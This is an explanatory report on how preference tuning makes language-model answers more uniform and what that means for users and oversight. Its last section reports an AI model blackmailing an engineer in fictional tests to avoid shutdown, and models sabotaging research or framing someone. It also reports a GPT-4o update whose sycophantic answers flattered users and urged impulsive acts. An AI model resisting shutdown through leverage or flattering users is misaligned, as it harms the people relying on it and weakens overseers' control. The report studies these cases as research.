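Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. It says "probably" in 40 answers, and 20 of those are wrong. The other 10 errors are among its 60 unhedged answers, an error rate of 17%. After tuning, it still gets 30 wrong but says "probably" only 10 times, and 5 of those answers are wrong. Now 25 of its 90 unhedged answers (28%) are wrong, so the model sounds more certain but its unhedged answers are less reliable. If tuning had also cut total errors to 10, with 5 still in the hedged answers, only 5 of the 90 unhedged answers (6%) would be wrong, and the loss of hedges would be justified.

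The words that remain are also hard to interpret. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use each uncertain phrase consistently, even if differently from people. They estimated a model's real confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict the sentence, then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing each phrase.

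For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence predicted the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset to within 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error rose to 0.26 on other datasets. The models ranked phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but largely because plain statements counted as one of the phrases. Without plain statements, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges is therefore some indication of its confidence, but its choice between "probably" and "possibly" is a much weaker one. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) similarly found that such words don't reliably match models' accuracy across datasets.

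Readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard trivia questions with the opening of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain". They relied on openings that expressed uncertainty about 10% of the time.

In a longer version with feedback, other participants saw 50 full answers. One group saw wording that always matched the answers' correctness, and made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20, and was right only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though the wording then matched the answers' correctness. A third group saw five correct answers with needless hedges instead, and recovered to 98%.

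## Do easy, ordinary requests change most?

There is a plausible argument that preference tuning changes answers to everyday requests more than answers to difficult or serious ones:

1. An ordinary open-ended request, such as one for a joke, has many acceptable answers.
2. Raters choose between acceptable answers mainly by style.
3. Tuning turns their preference into a strong habit, so the model settles on one style.
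4. Answers to these requests therefore change most.

An "ordinary" request can be common, easy, low-stakes or open-ended, but the reasoning depends only on whether it is open-ended. The conclusion also compares open-ended requests with all others, although the premises are only about open-ended ones.

### Choosing between acceptable answers

Open-ended requests have many acceptable answers, but preference tuning can only choose among answers that the starting model gives. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, SFT removed about half of the variety in stories before preference tuning began.

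The evidence only partly supports the premise about style. Lin and colleagues found that the tokens that shifted most during tuning were mostly stylistic, but this shows how the model changed, not what raters preferred. Some of those tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", belong to refusals, which involve more than style. Raters do tend to favor lists and familiar text, so style matters to them, but this doesn't show that it matters more than clarity or useful detail.

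The argument may hold even if raters don't agree about style. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that Bradley–Terry rewards have no diminishing returns. Suppose raters prefer one answer to a decent reference answer 99% of the time, and another answer 99.9% of the time. A person might see little difference between the two, but their rewards differ by 2.3. Tuning multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by 10 when β is 1, and by about 10 billion when β is 0.1. A reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, so tuning may amplify its errors. The model could then keep telling one joke that raters don't especially like.

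Wang and colleagues replace the reward with one that rises steeply for poor answers and levels off for good ones. In the same example, the better answer becomes only 1.01 times as likely with β at 1, and about 1.1 times as likely with β at 0.1. For helpfulness, they usually set the leveling-off point at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers. A small PaLM 2 model tuned this way won more comparisons than one tuned with the ordinary reward at the same KL divergence. How strongly tuning favors some good answers over others therefore depends partly on how developers scale the reward.

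### How far one request moves

To compare requests, it helps to have a measure of how much tuning changes the answers to each one. The KL divergence from the starting model is a natural choice. For small changes, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives:

KL ≈ Var(reward) / (2β²)

Var(reward) is the variance of the reward across the starting model's answers to that request. If those answers all earn about the same reward, tuning should do little to change how often the model gives each one.

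The formula follows from a proof in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026). If t = 1/β is the strength of tuning, the KL divergence grows at a rate of t × Var(reward) as t increases from zero, where the variance is over the answers of the model tuned to strength t. While tuning is weak, this variance stays close to the starting model's, so the total KL divergence is about t²/2 × the starting model's Var(reward). *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) has the same expansion for the more general case of two models tuned on different rewards.

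Suppose a model tells four jokes equally often, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. With β at 0.1, tuning raises the top joke's share from 25% to 81%. The KL divergence is 0.71, so the tuned model's answers are about twice as likely as they were before, on a geometric average.

Now suppose the model refuses a dangerous request 10% of the time, and the reward for refusing is 1 higher than for complying. With the same β, the tuned model refuses more than 99.9% of the time. The KL divergence is 2.3, so the tuned model's typical choice is about ten times as likely as before. By this measure, tuning changes answers to the dangerous request far more than answers to the request for a joke.

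The formula gives a good estimate for the jokes but not for the refusals:

| Request, with β at 0.1 | KL from the formula | Exact KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four jokes | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 equally likely birthday messages, rewards with a standard deviation of 0.2 | 2.0 | about 2.0 |
| Dangerous request, refused 10% of the time at first | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Dangerous request, refused 90% of the time at first | 4.5 | 0.1 |

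The formula overestimates the change for refusals because the variance shrinks as one choice takes over. If all the probability moves to one answer that started with probability p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p), which is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. If a model already refuses most dangerous requests after SFT, preference tuning toward refusal therefore changes it little.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that, for changes of any size, the KL divergence at the optimum is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. So if tuning can't raise the average reward for a request, it won't change the answers.

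None of these formulas includes the stakes of a request. The stakes affect tuning only if they change the rewards, for example because raters strongly prefer a refusal. If raters don't notice that a request is dangerous, the danger has no effect.

### Changing most, narrowing most and mattering most

By KL divergence, the answers to the dangerous request change more, but the answers to the joke request lose more variety. The effective number of jokes falls from 4 to about 2. The effective number of answers to the dangerous request falls from 1.4 to 1.0, if we count only refusing and complying as different answers.

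The claim could still hold for the total effect. The dangerous request's KL divergence is about 3.2 times that of the joke request, so jokes contribute more change overall if people ask for them more than 3.2 times as often, which seems likely for most chatbots. But a sum of KL divergences doesn't account for how much each change matters, and few people would consider a repeated joke as serious as a dangerous answer.

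### What easiness does

If a request is easy, that should usually reduce how much preference tuning changes the model's answer. When the starting model sometimes gets a question wrong, the difference between right and wrong answers adds to the variance of the reward. That source of variance disappears if the model always gets the question right, leaving only differences such as style and detail.

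Whether easy open-ended requests change more than difficult questions then depends on β. Suppose a model gets a difficult question right half the time, and the reward for a right answer is 2 higher than for a wrong one. With β at 1, the KL divergence is 0.33 for this question and 0.02 for the birthday messages. With β at 0.1, the birthday messages change more, with a KL divergence of 2.0 compared with 0.69 for the question. The question's KL divergence can't exceed 0.69 because right answers already had half the probability. The birthday messages can change more because there are many of them, and concentrating the probability on a few is a large change.

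On a harder question, where only one in 1,000 of the model's answers is correct, the exact solution with β at 0.1 makes a correct answer almost certain, which gives a KL divergence of 6.9. But actual training might hardly change the model, because it would seldom sample a correct answer to learn from.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). The training signal for a request is close to zero when the model's answers have nearly equal rewards, even if all the answers are bad. In a simplified setting, they also showed that the time reinforcement learning needs to learn the right answer grows at least in proportion to one over the variance of the reward. SFT needs far less time because it supplies the right answer directly.

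They then trained GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models, with PPO on seven datasets and compared individual requests. For three of the datasets, they report the correlation between the spread of rewards before training and the size of the change in average reward:

| Dataset | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo (describing a table in a sentence) | 0.46 | 0.16 |
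| IMDB (continuing film reviews) | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On the first two datasets, reinforcement learning changed requests with little spread less than other requests, while SFT changed requests more evenly. The correlations for the two methods are equal on IMDB because most requests with little spread already had high rewards, so neither method changed them much.

This is fairly good evidence that the spread of rewards matters, especially because the study compares individual requests. But the models were small, the rewards didn't come from human feedback, and the researchers measured changes in average reward rather than in the range of answers. Their results also suggest that answers to a request can change little either because the model always answers it well or because it always answers it badly.

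### Difficulty in the Olmo 3 models

Karouzos and colleagues write that "easier tasks with a dominant solution strategy collapse the most". Their example is from the Think line after SFT, which kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 54% on harder geometry problems. Both figures come from SFT, so they are not evidence about preference tuning. The pattern also disappears when all eight tasks with accuracy figures are included:

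| Task | Think: accuracy after SFT | Think: diversity kept after SFT | Instruct: accuracy after SFT | Instruct: change in remaining diversity at DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 92% | 36% | 73% | +34% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 87% | 27% | 63% | −15% |
| IFEval (rules of form) | 78% | 55% | 79% | −10% |
| Algebra | 76% | 37% | 56% | −46% |
| Geometry | 50% | 54% | 26% | −46% |
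| MBPP (short programs) | 41% | 28% | 32% | −34% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 18% | 40% | 32% | −69% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 10% | 34% | 9% | −52% |

In the Think line, the rank correlation between accuracy and diversity kept is about zero. The last two columns are more relevant because they show the effect of DPO. There, the tasks on which the Instruct model was most accurate tended to lose the least diversity, the opposite of the claim that easy requests change most. The rank correlation between accuracy and the change at DPO is about 0.8.

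That correlation comes from only eight tasks, which differ in much more than difficulty. SFT had already removed between 39% and 73% of the base model's diversity on the four tasks that lost the least diversity during DPO, compared with about 10% on the other four. The last column measures change relative to the diversity left after SFT, but a model whose answers have already narrowed may also have less variance in its rewards. DPO may have had little effect on the easier tasks because SFT had already narrowed the answers, rather than because the tasks were easy.

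### Simple instructions and demanding ones

A comparison closer to everyday use is between Alpaca's short general instructions and WildBench's more demanding requests. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| | Alpaca, Think | WildBench, Think | Alpaca, Instruct | WildBench, Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | −56 | −52 | −47 | −61 |
| DPO | −7 | −2 | −15 | −2 |
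| Reinforcement learning | +9 | +6 | −2 | −1 |
| Left at the end | 46% | 52% | 35% | 35% |

DPO removed more diversity from the answers to simple instructions in both lines. This is the study's best evidence for the claim, because it concerns preference tuning and general requests. But the two sets of prompts aren't matched. The models' answers to WildBench were nearly three times as long on average as their answers to Alpaca, and between 20% and 26% of WildBench's text also appeared in the SFT data, compared with 0.4% of Alpaca's. SFT may have trained the models more directly on requests like WildBench's and left less for DPO to change.

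Other tasks fit the claim less well. Stories allow a wider range of answers than news summaries do, but DPO in the Instruct line removed 18% of the remaining diversity from stories and about 70% from summaries in each of the two news datasets.

Over the whole of training, simple instructions lost slightly less diversity than the average for all 15 tasks in both lines. The contested questions in PRISM lost 78% in both lines. The largest losses, 80% and 82%, were on XSum, where the model summarizes a news article in one sentence.

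### Comparisons in other models

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and tuned models on tasks including exam questions, news, stories and prompts made of random characters. They measured the *branching factor*, roughly the effective number of next tokens at each step. Tuning reduced it two- to fivefold overall. The largest reduction, about tenfold, was for the random characters, the least ordinary task, since hardly anyone sends such prompts.

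The comparison includes both SFT and preference tuning, and how much each contributes varies even on a single task. For stories from the 7B OLMo 2 model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13B model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. A ranking of requests by how much preference tuning changes the answers might therefore differ between two sizes of the same model.

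*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) provides some indirect support for the claim that easy, ordinary requests change most. It compares base and tuned models token by token on maths, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. Most of the strong disagreements occurred where the base model gave no token a probability above 50%, although only 11% of all positions met that condition. If open-ended requests have more such positions, tuning has more opportunities to change the answer. But when the base model's most likely token has a probability of only 9%, a tiny change in probabilities can put a different token first, so disagreement about the top token exaggerates how much the probabilities changed.

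Averages over a task can also hide large differences between requests. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, drawing ten answers to each question from each model and grouping them by shared wording. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 for the base model to 3.58 for the instruct model. All ten of the instruct model's answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions, while the rest averaged about 4.6 groups. Comparing one dataset with another won't explain such differences between questions in the same dataset.

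### A direct test

A better experiment would compare pairs of prompts that differ in only one property:

| Property | Prompt with less of it | Prompt with more of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common | "Write a limerick about a tapir." | "Write a limerick about a cat." |
| Easy | "Which asteroid was the tenth to be discovered?" | "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" |
| Low-stakes | "How many millilitres are in a teaspoon? It's for my baby's medicine." | "How many millilitres are in a teaspoon? It's for a cake." |
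| Open-ended | "What is the largest living bird?" | "Name a bird." |

Each property would need hundreds of pairs, because no pair would be perfect. For example, the word "cat" may be easier to rhyme than "tapir".

Researchers could then take a model with public checkpoints and sample many answers to each prompt after SFT, after preference tuning and after verifiable-reward training. To estimate the KL divergence for one stage, they would calculate the log probability of each of the later model's answers under the models before and after that stage, then average the difference. Longer answers have more tokens in which to differ, so the results should include the change per token as well as per answer. The base model would need a few worked examples in its prompt to keep it on task.

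The same data would show where in an answer the change occurs. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, giving both versions the same preceding text at every position. The difference was largest at the opening and then fell sharply. If preference tuning also acts mainly on openings, answers to a joke request and a legal question might change by similar amounts in the first few words and by different amounts only after that.

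Finally, the reward model used in training could score the SFT model's answers to every prompt. If the spread of those scores predicted the KL divergence and the four properties added nothing, answers to ordinary requests would change more than others only where their rewards varied more. If answers to open-ended prompts still changed more than answers to other prompts with the same spread, the number of available answers would matter as well, as it does for the birthday messages when β is small.

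## What the changes mean for users

Someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding toast sees only one toast. If it is good, it matters little to them that thousands of other people received something similar. The similarity may matter to guests who attend many weddings and hear several of these toasts.

*Echoes in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which ideas that people produced with a language model's help were as diverse within each person's list as unaided ideas, but less diverse across the group. A simple example shows how something similar can happen. Suppose ten friends each know a different wedding toast, then switch to a chatbot that offers them all the same three. Each friend now has three toasts instead of one, but the group has three instead of ten.

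### Writing with a tuned or an untuned model

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) comes closest to a causal test of tuning. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to write opinion essays of about 300 words on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model davinci (GPT-3), and one with text-davinci-003, an InstructGPT model tuned on human feedback. The order and topics were random. With either model, writers could press the Tab key to see five continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They produced 300 essays, ten on each topic in each setting.

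A chat model then summarized each essay as a list of about seven key points, and the researchers measured how much the wording of these points overlapped between essays on the same topic:

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions accepted | none offered | 71% | 70% |
| Share of the essay written by the model | 0% | 36% | 32% |
| Average similarity to other essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
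| Distinct key points, at one of four thresholds | 79% | 78% | 74% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or alone, and the latter two groups didn't differ significantly from each other. InstructGPT's suggestions can explain its effect, because the five continuations it showed on the screen overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11). Writers relied on both models about equally, so the amount of AI text can't explain the difference. The key points that writers contributed themselves were no more alike with one model than with the other.

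The effect is small. Essays written with InstructGPT were 8% more similar to one another than essays written without a model, and those written with GPT-3 were 3% more similar. About a third of the increase with InstructGPT might therefore come from using any language model, although the 3% difference could be due to chance.

The models are also old. People wrote with them between March and July 2023, and OpenAI has since withdrawn both. The two models differed in more than preference tuning, because text-davinci-003 had also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and came from a later base model than davinci. The writers used a kind of autocomplete, whereas a person today can ask a chatbot for the whole essay.

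### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) also measured the benefit to the individual. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote unaided. A second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

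Stories from the group with five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which here meant suitability for the audience and for publication. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% for novelty and 3.7% for usefulness. Less creative writers, as measured by a separate word test, benefited most. Their stories scored up to 26.6% higher for writing quality, which brought them level with those of the most creative writers, whose scores hardly changed.

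The stories also became more alike. Each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale when writers were offered one idea, and by 0.72 when they were offered five. These increases were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. Writers offered five ideas gained more in quality than those offered one, with no larger increase in similarity.

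Doshi and Hauser compare this to a *social dilemma*, in which each person benefits from making a choice, but everyone is worse off if all make it. Suppose ten writers publish in the same magazine. Using AI gives a writer 2 points but makes the magazine a little more monotonous, which takes 0.3 points from each of the ten. Each writer is 1.7 points better off using AI, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each gains 2 points and loses 3, ending up 1 point worse off than if none had used it.

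The experiment shows the gain and the growing similarity, but it didn't measure how much that similarity lowers ratings. Each rater read only six stories, two on each topic, and so had little chance to tire of a plot. If monotony lowered each writer's score by 0.1 points instead of 0.3, all ten would still be better off with AI.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues that the experiment's design caused the convergence. Every writer with the same topic drew on ideas from the same fixed prompt, so the ideas were already alike before anyone started writing. The paper proposes generating ideas from a range of AI personas instead, and reports results that support this explanation. This is a fair criticism of the claim that working with AI necessarily makes stories alike. But many people send a chatbot much the same short request,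 so the fixed prompt may be fairly realistic.

### Pooling the experiments

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 measurements from 19 studies and found that people who used generative AI produced work that was more alike in meaning than people who did not. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time, a random AI-assisted piece would be closer to the rest of its group than a random unassisted piece would be to its own. If AI made no difference, the figure would be 50%. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, did not explain the effect.

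The effect was stronger for tasks with a defined goal, such as improving public transport, than for very open ones, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This doesn't quite fit the idea that the most open-ended requests are affected most. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, people may depend more on a chatbot's predictable suggestions when a problem calls for a specific solution. If people ignore most of a model's answers, those answers could therefore be very alike without making people's work equally alike.

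In a smaller set of studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas still seemed more alike. Padmakumar and He found no such influence on the passages people wrote themselves, but they studied single sessions. De Rooij and Biskjaer call their evidence on lasting effects preliminary. They also stress that they did not find a loss of creativity, since a person's work can improve while becoming more like everyone else's.

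### Writing outside the laboratory

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence in published writing in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. Their study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. One part tracks Reddit stories, local news from the site Patch and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onward. The researchers calculated the variance of the texts' writing complexity scores for each month. Low variance means that the texts were about equally complex, but they could still express different ideas.

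After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in all three collections. Only the local news had a significant immediate drop. In the abstracts, the variance was already declining and then fell nearly three times as fast. In the Reddit stories, it started to decline after the release, having had no clear trend before.

The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months predicted later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news. The Reddit result is tentative because the researchers looked back 20 months, and the data included only about two years after ChatGPT's release.

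Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment is stronger evidence. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and they report that this cut the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50%. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical distance from the average fell by 11 to 29%. They print twelve results for two plain instructions, to rephrase the text or to correct its grammar and syntax. The variance fell in eleven of these and rose by 23% in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the abstracts.

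Rewriting also removed some clues about the author. Programs trained to guess traits such as age, personality or party from a person's writing scored about 6 points lower on the rewritten versions, on a 100-point accuracy measure. They also misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often. Losing these clues could harm someone whose writing would otherwise have revealed signs of depression, though it could help someone who would rather not be profiled. The researchers trained the programs only on original texts, so training on rewritten ones might recover some of the lost accuracy.

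More varied wording can hide that ideas are becoming more alike. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared personal statements written before and after ChatGPT's release by a total of 372,793 college applicants. The later statements used more varied words but less varied ideas, both within each essay and between essays. Raters still found them more creative, even when considering many essays together. Other changes in admissions could have contributed to the before-and-after difference, but three controlled experiments also linked the pattern to AI use.

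### When editing changes the argument

People may mind a model changing what they meant to say more than they mind it making them sound like others. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. They classed 27 of the 55 as heavy users, who had the model write about 40% or more of their text.

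Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied as people who wrote unaided. Light users' essays and ratings resembled those of the unaided group.

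The trial randomized access to the model, but people decided how much to use it. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. A neutral answer may also be reasonable. The result fits the two-sided answers that Lake and colleagues found in Llama 2 Chat, but it is weaker evidence than it seems from the 68.9% figure.

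A second experiment avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, that came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revise the same first drafts. The students' revisions shifted the essays' meaning slightly and in many directions, while all three models shifted it further and in the same direction, toward a region of meaning that no student essay had occupied.

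The models sometimes altered the argument even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. In the Claude model's version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but the conclusion is still that America isn't ready, now without "perhaps". The prompt included the expert's comments, which might have invited changes of substance, but Abdulhai and colleagues report that the comments reduced the shift.

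Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewriting preserved meaning, with 87% of rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Both findings can be true, because an essay can change sides and still score very high on embedding similarity. Even texts written independently can score high. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used OpenAI's embeddings, stories by unaided writers had an average similarity of 0.83 to AI ideas the writers had never seen. A score of 0.95 is therefore good evidence that a text is still about the same thing, but not that it still makes the same claim.

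Some people receive AI-written text without having asked for it. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detector classed as AI-written. The AI reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on whether the work could be reproduced, and less likely to comment on its clarity. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. (The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, which these averages don't support.)

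### The effect of AI and the effect of tuning

Apart from Padmakumar and He's experiment, all these studies used only tuned models. They compared people who use AI with people who don't, or text before and after a model edited it. Dolan notes that the meta-analysis only accepted experiments that compared people using AI with people working alone. Its average effect therefore includes everything that might make AI-assisted work alike, from the models' shared training data to people simply seeing suggestions.

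People shown the same examples tend to produce similar ideas even when no AI is involved, which psychologists call *fixation*. De Rooij and Biskjaer note that their own results resemble this effect. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers received no ideas from anyone, so some of the convergence might also have appeared with ideas from a person. A third group that received ideas from other people would make the comparison fairer.

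To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers would need to repeat Padmakumar and He's experiment using one model's public checkpoints from before and after the tuning. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) says that earlier studies of groups have tested only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. The new experiment should therefore include a chatbot that writes whole drafts as well as one that completes sentences.

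### Where sameness helps and where it harms

Many users would accept some loss of variety for better answers. Judges usually prefer tuned models' answers to base models', and raters preferred the AI-assisted stories and the later college essays. The preference depends on the task, though. The writers in Padmakumar and He's study accepted the base model's suggestions as often as the tuned model's, but they were continuing essays, which suits a base model better than answering requests does.

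Sameness can also be what the user needs. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types according to what should vary between answers. The first two columns below use five of their examples, and the third gives a made-up case of someone who would notice the repetition:

| Request | What can usefully vary | Who might lose if it never does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing | Nobody |
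| How many divisors 196 has | The method | A student who didn't follow the first explanation |
| Why Isaac Newton is famous | The perspective on the facts | A teacher reading thirty essays |
| A good Mother's Day gift | The suggestion | The same user a year later |
| A riddle | The riddle | Anyone who has heard it |

Adding variety to every kind of answer would make some answers worse. When Jain and colleagues gave models general instructions to diversify, the models gave about two different answers in five attempts at questions with one correct answer, so at least one was wrong. With instructions suited to the type of request, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet kept to a single answer on these questions and gave more varied responses to creative requests. But this depends on the model recognizing the type of request, which the commercial models did about 85% of the time and the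 open-weight models only about half the time.

Human writing has conventions too. Abstracts were becoming more alike in complexity before ChatGPT existed, and this may help readers find a paper's main result quickly. Invoices don't need an original format either. Conventions are more of a problem when a text is meant to distinguish one person from another, as in a college application, or to express a personal feeling, as in a condolence letter.

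Users can also ask for variety, and changing the prompt often works. But someone who sees one good answer can't tell whether others received the same one, and much of the benefit of asking for something different goes to other people. An applicant whose essay will be compared with hundreds of others has more reason to ask than someone writing a single birthday card.

Users can also stay involved in coming up with ideas. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people first wrote stories without AI and later worked with it in one of three randomly assigned ways. When AI did most of the creative work, the similarity of the stories' genres rose from 0.53 to about 0.59. It didn't rise significantly when people continued to help find the idea and outline the plot. Some of the increase may have occurred because the stories with the most AI involvement mixed more genres each,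 4.1 on average instead of 3.5. With only nine genres to choose from, stories that mix more of them are more likely to overlap.

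## What the changes mean for oversight

*Oversight* is people's ability to notice what a model does and correct it. A user sees one answer at a time, but developers and outside researchers can compare thousands. Changes in everyday answers could affect their oversight in three ways. Ordinary chats may reveal a fault in the reward before it does serious harm. Asking a model the same question again is a less useful check if it always gives the same answer. Models that have become alike may miss one another's mistakes when developers use them as judges.

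### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared toward pleasing users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

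The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation.

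A small extra signal can reverse a model's behavior. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a candid comment on a business plan 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the starting model writes both equally often. With β at 0.1, a model that exactly optimizes the RLHF objective writes the flattering comment 12% of the time. If user ratings add 0.3 to the flattering comment's reward, it scores 0.1 higher than the candid one, and its share rises to 73%.

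Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests of behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company launched the model because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

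The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattering answer can do well on all of these. The reward signal that OpenAI suspects of causing the fault has the same weakness. The testers noticed something was off because they judged the answers by more than their popularity. Ordinary chats revealed the problem within days, but only after OpenAI had released the model to everyone.

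OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, try an opt-in test phase for some updates, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

### Whether everyday behavior predicts serious cases

A model's comments on a business plan may reveal little about what it would do with access to a company's email. Anthropic found a gap between chat and action in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, such as a way to send emails. That training had been enough when people mostly chatted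 with the models, but it was not enough for models that act on their own.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations, which offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Added training examples | Rate of misbehavior |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
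| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% or less |
| The same chats without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice chats worked as well as the test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text, even though the AI in them had no tools and faced no temptation itself. The model trained on the chats also did better in a broader audit of its behavior. So training on fairly ordinary conversations can carry over to very different situations.

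But it did so only when the answers were good enough. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, most of the benefit disappeared. The answers look like reasonable advice with or without the final rewrite, so someone reading a few everyday answers might not be able to tell which version a model had learned from.

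These experiments test whether training carries over, not whether a model's everyday behavior predicts its behavior in serious cases. Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence on the second question. Among models they trained on documents about the constitution, those that showed better knowledge of its contents also gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values and did better on the blackmail test. But these models differed mainly in their training documents, and this difference could have affected all three scores. The relationship might not hold between models from different developers.

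Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behavior they learned from beforehand. The tuning examples alone are therefore not enough to predict what a model will do in other situations.

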